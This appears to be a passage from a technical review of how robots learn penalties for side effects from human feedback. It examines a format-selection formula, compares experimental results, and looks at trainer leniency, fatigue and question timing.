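Leniency can also lead the robot to ask fewer questions about harm. The model starts by predicting that everything is safe, so a trainer who approves of a knock confirms the prediction, and the gap between predictions and answers does not grow. If a trainer approves of 80% of the mild damage the robot asks about, three such questions in the first round will all receive approval about half the time. The robot may then ask only one question per round about that kind of damage, or stop asking early because its predictions match the answers. The researchers did not test this case.

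### A problem in the formula for choosing a format

The robot picks the format f with the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V_f × C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

where ψ(f) is the chance of a reply, C(f) is the effort for the trainer, t is the number of the current round, and n_f is how often the trainer has replied in that format. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero and has nothing to do with the trainer's error rate. The square root gives a bonus to formats the robot has seldom received.

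V_f is supposed to be the format's information gain. According to the text, the method maximises it, but the formula in both the first version and the published 2026 version divides by it, which favours formats with a low V_f. Suppose approval has a reply chance of 0.9, an effort of 1 and a V_f of 0.2, while corrections have a reply chance of 0.8, an effort of 2 and a V_f of 0.6. Ignoring the bonus, the printed formula gives approval a score of 4.5 and corrections 0.67. Multiplying by V_f instead gives 0.18 and 0.24, so the robot would choose corrections.

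One possible explanation is that V_f is misnamed. The robot calculates it after retraining, as the remaining divergence between the answers and the new predictions. A low value then means that the retrained model fits the answers well, so dividing by V_f makes some sense. But the text would then be misleading too, and a format would also score well if its answers only confirmed what the model already predicted. V_f also starts at zero for every format, so the printed formula needs a special rule for the first round.

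### Results in simulation and with people

The researchers tested the method in four simulated settings. One robot crossed a city where it could damage grass, another had to get past vases, and a third pushed a box that it could wrap before crossing hazard zones. In these three settings, programs answered the robots' questions. The fourth setting, which appears only in the first version of the paper, was the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. There the robot learned from recordings of what people did and where they looked.

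The comparison robots included one that learned nothing, one that knew every penalty, and others that always chose the cheapest format, the format most likely to get a reply, or random states. Another used reward inference, which estimates how reliably a person answers in each format. Adaptive feedback selection did about as little damage as the other learners or less, but it often took longer routes. These are the average costs of reaching the goal in the published version:

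| Robot | City | Vases | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned nothing | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Reward inference | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive feedback selection | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Knew every penalty | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

In the city, the method's routes had a 26% higher cost than those of the robot that knew every penalty, so the method was probably avoiding some harmless places. The first version reported a cost of 49.2 there and 63.0 with the vases, so the results are not very stable. In Freeway, where a collision also sets the chicken back, the method's cost was 1,727, compared with 61,661 for the robot that learned nothing.

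After two pilot studies with 12 and 10 people, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* reports a test with 30 people and a real robot arm. The arm had to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting the objects in between, some of them fragile. Each person trained it in four ways, with these average penalties:

| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty | Standard error |
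|---|---|---|
| Adaptive feedback selection | 3.83 | 1.21 |
| Reward inference | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Chosen states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 |
| Random states, adaptive format | 11.55 | 1.57 |

Choosing the states well cut the penalty by two thirds, which is good evidence that a robot should be selective about what it asks. The advantage over reward inference is much less certain. The difference of 1.17 is smaller than the standard error of 1.21, and the paper reports no significance test.

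This is the most relevant experiment with real people, because the robot learned penalties for damage. But participants knew which damage to look for, as in the bottle experiment, and the researchers had also shown them examples of safe and harmful movements.

### What the method assumes about trainers

The method assumes that every answer is accurate. The researchers acknowledge that biased feedback could cause side effects and say that detecting and correcting this bias is an open challenge.

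One partial remedy is to test the trainer first. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) had people give ten responses for each of five goals that the researchers already knew, so a test of that length would require 50 responses before the real lesson begins. A single reliability score also cannot distinguish a careless trainer from one who consistently forgives mild damage, so the test would have to count mistaken approvals separately.

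The method also assumes that the chance of a reply, ψ, stays the same over time and in every state. Feedback decline contradicts the assumption about time, at least where people can ignore a request. The assumption about states conflicts with the paper's introduction, which describes someone who will make detailed corrections near a fragile vase but give only quick approvals during routine movement. In the arm study, people estimated ψ for each format during practice, before the main part of the session could tire them.

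The bonus in the formula could make fatigue worse. If the trainer ignores a request for a demonstration, n_f stays the same while t rises, so the bonus for demonstrations grows. After 100 rounds, a format that the trainer has answered 25 times has a bonus of 0.43, and one answered only once has a bonus of 2.15. A trainer too tired to demonstrate would tend to get more requests for demonstrations, and each ignored request would still use some of the budget.

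### Approval, rankings, corrections and demonstrations

The format of a question affects how easily a trainer can be lenient, how much work the answer takes, and what mistakes the robot makes when it turns the answer into labels:

| Format | Room for leniency | Typical labelling error |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: is this action safe? | The trainer can say yes to damage | Mild damage gets the severe penalty |
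| Ranking: which of two actions is safer? | Little, because the trainer must choose | One action counts as harmful even if both are safe |
| Correction: stop the robot and show a better action | The trainer can let damage pass to save effort | Every action except the correction counts as harmful |
| Demonstration: show a safe action | Little, because the trainer never has to disapprove | Any action that differs from the demonstration counts as harmful |

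Participants in the arm study rated the workload of giving approval at 2.11 out of 7 and of giving demonstrations at 2.62, the only significant difference between formats. In the simulations, corrections reduced damage with the fewest samples. Rankings did poorly alone but better when combined with corrections.

In one variant of approval, the robot also asks how severe the damage is whenever the trainer disapproves. This fixes the labelling error. A lenient trainer might also find it easier to report "mild damage" than to just say no, although nobody has tested that.

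Rankings avoid leniency because a trainer who would approve of both actions still has to name the safer one. But harm is rare, so most choices provide no information about it. Among 100 random pairs from the 1,000-action example, about 96 would contain two safe actions, and the robot would wrongly mark one action in each as severely harmful. It would correctly mark only about four harmful actions.

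A robot that averaged those labels would learn a penalty of about 4.9 for an ordinary move and 9.9 for hitting the vase. The direct route, with five ordinary moves and one knock, would have a total penalty of 6 + 24.5 + 9.9 = 40.4. The 12 moves round the vase would total 12 + 58.8 = 70.8, so the robot would take the direct route and hit the vase. A button for "both are fine" would prevent this, but it would give lenient trainers an easy answer again.

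If trainers have to interrupt the robot to correct it, they can again stay silent. *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from interventions, models people as stepping in only when their own action seems considerably better than what they expect the robot to do, with a threshold that depends on the effort of intervening. In a simple version, the probability of stepping in is Φ(d − c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is how much better the person's action seems and c is the effort. If d is 2 and tiredness raises c from 1 to 3, the probability falls from 84% to 16%.

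In the arm study, people first judged a simulated movement and had to guide the arm by hand only if they called it unsafe. Approving was therefore less work than objecting, which could encourage leniency. Physical corrections are also hard to interpret. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that pulling an arm away from a laptop also changes its posture and the length of its path, so the robot may learn the wrong reason for the correction.

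Demonstrations don't require the trainer to disapprove of anything, but they are tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people rated the physical demand of guiding a robot by hand at 31.7 on average, compared with 3.8 for choosing between options. Demonstrations can also mislead the robot. If a trainer steered it left round a vase, it would mark the equally safe route on the right as harmful.

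### Whether people keep giving advice for longer

A trainer can also tell the robot what to do next. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 20 people helped a simulated car build up enough speed to climb a hill. Ten judged the car's last action as right or wrong, and ten recommended left or right for the next one. Everyone could skip any step and stop when the car had learned or when they were tired of helping.

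People who gave recommendations did so on more than twice as many steps as the judges gave judgements (p = 0.037), and their input was nearly twice as accurate. They also responded to nearly twice the share of steps, although this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Both groups were about equally happy with the time they had spent. On average, 66% of a judge's judgements were positive.

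Delay may explain much of the gap in accuracy. People had half a second per step. A late "go left" was usually still good advice one step later, but a late "wrong" was applied to a different action, which might have been right. The advantage of advice should shrink if the robot waits for an answer.

Recommendations could help a tired or lenient trainer, who can signal "go left" with one key press and without criticising the robot. But a penalty learner would still need to work out whether going straight on was harmful or just slower. The trainer must also know the right action, and Bignold and colleagues explained the best strategy to all their participants beforehand.

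### When questions become a burden

Too many questions annoy people. Bignold and colleagues describe a study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which a stream of questions left teachers bored and frustrated. Some said they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. People reacted similarly when they repeatedly had to tell a film recommendation system whether it was right. Trainers who are forced to answer may therefore answer carelessly instead of staying silent, and careless answers are worse than silence for a robot that treats every answer as accurate.

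A few questions seem harmless. Coroiu and colleagues found no credible difference in mental workload between people who answered about nine prompts in a session of up to 15 minutes and people who chose when to respond. *EgoAsk* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot's questions improved its learning but did not significantly shorten the teaching. Control over the interaction also mattered to its participants.

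Better questions can also be easier to answer. A robot that asks only where it is unsure may offer two nearly identical routes, which the trainer cannot tell apart either. Landolfi, Losey and Sadigh helped develop a method that looks for questions the robot cannot answer but the person can, and that detects when further questions are no longer worth asking. In the user study for *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), people found questions easier when the questions also revealed what the robot had learned so far. Explanations also reduced the workload in *Asking Smarter Questions*.

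### Timing questions around fatigue

Some recent methods treat the trainer's attention as a limited resource. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, present SPARQ, which asks for help only when learning has stalled or got worse. It also has a fixed budget and a waiting period after each question. They tested it on a simulated arm picking up a cube, with a program as the trainer:

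| When the robot asked | Success rate | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 27% |
| At random | 100% | 13% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13% |

SPARQ halved the number of questions, but so did asking at random, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of the task. SPARQ would also be poor at catching side effects. A robot that drives through vases while delivering cups is still making good progress on the delivery, so SPARQ would not prompt it to ask.

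SPARQ limits questions without estimating how tired the trainer is. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) considers fatigue and mood when choosing which of several people should label an item. A household robot could likewise ask whoever has answered the fewest questions that day.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a human expert's accuracy changes as they handle more cases. A system decides which cases to classify itself and which to hand to the expert. The simulated expert improves during a warm-up and then becomes less accurate along an S-shaped curve. Only the cases handed over add to the expert's fatigue. The simulation leaves out recovery during short breaks, and it does not involve training robots.

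The same idea would change what a robot learns from a "no". Suppose 2% of the actions it asks about are harmful, and the trainer is equally accurate about harmful and harmless ones:

| Trainer's accuracy | Chance that an action is harmful after one "no" |
|---|---|
| 95% | 28% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 60% | 3% |

A robot using this curve would ask its most important questions after the warm-up but before accuracy began to fall, and give later answers less weight. It would also have to save some questions for later, because it might not encounter its first vase until the trainer was tired.
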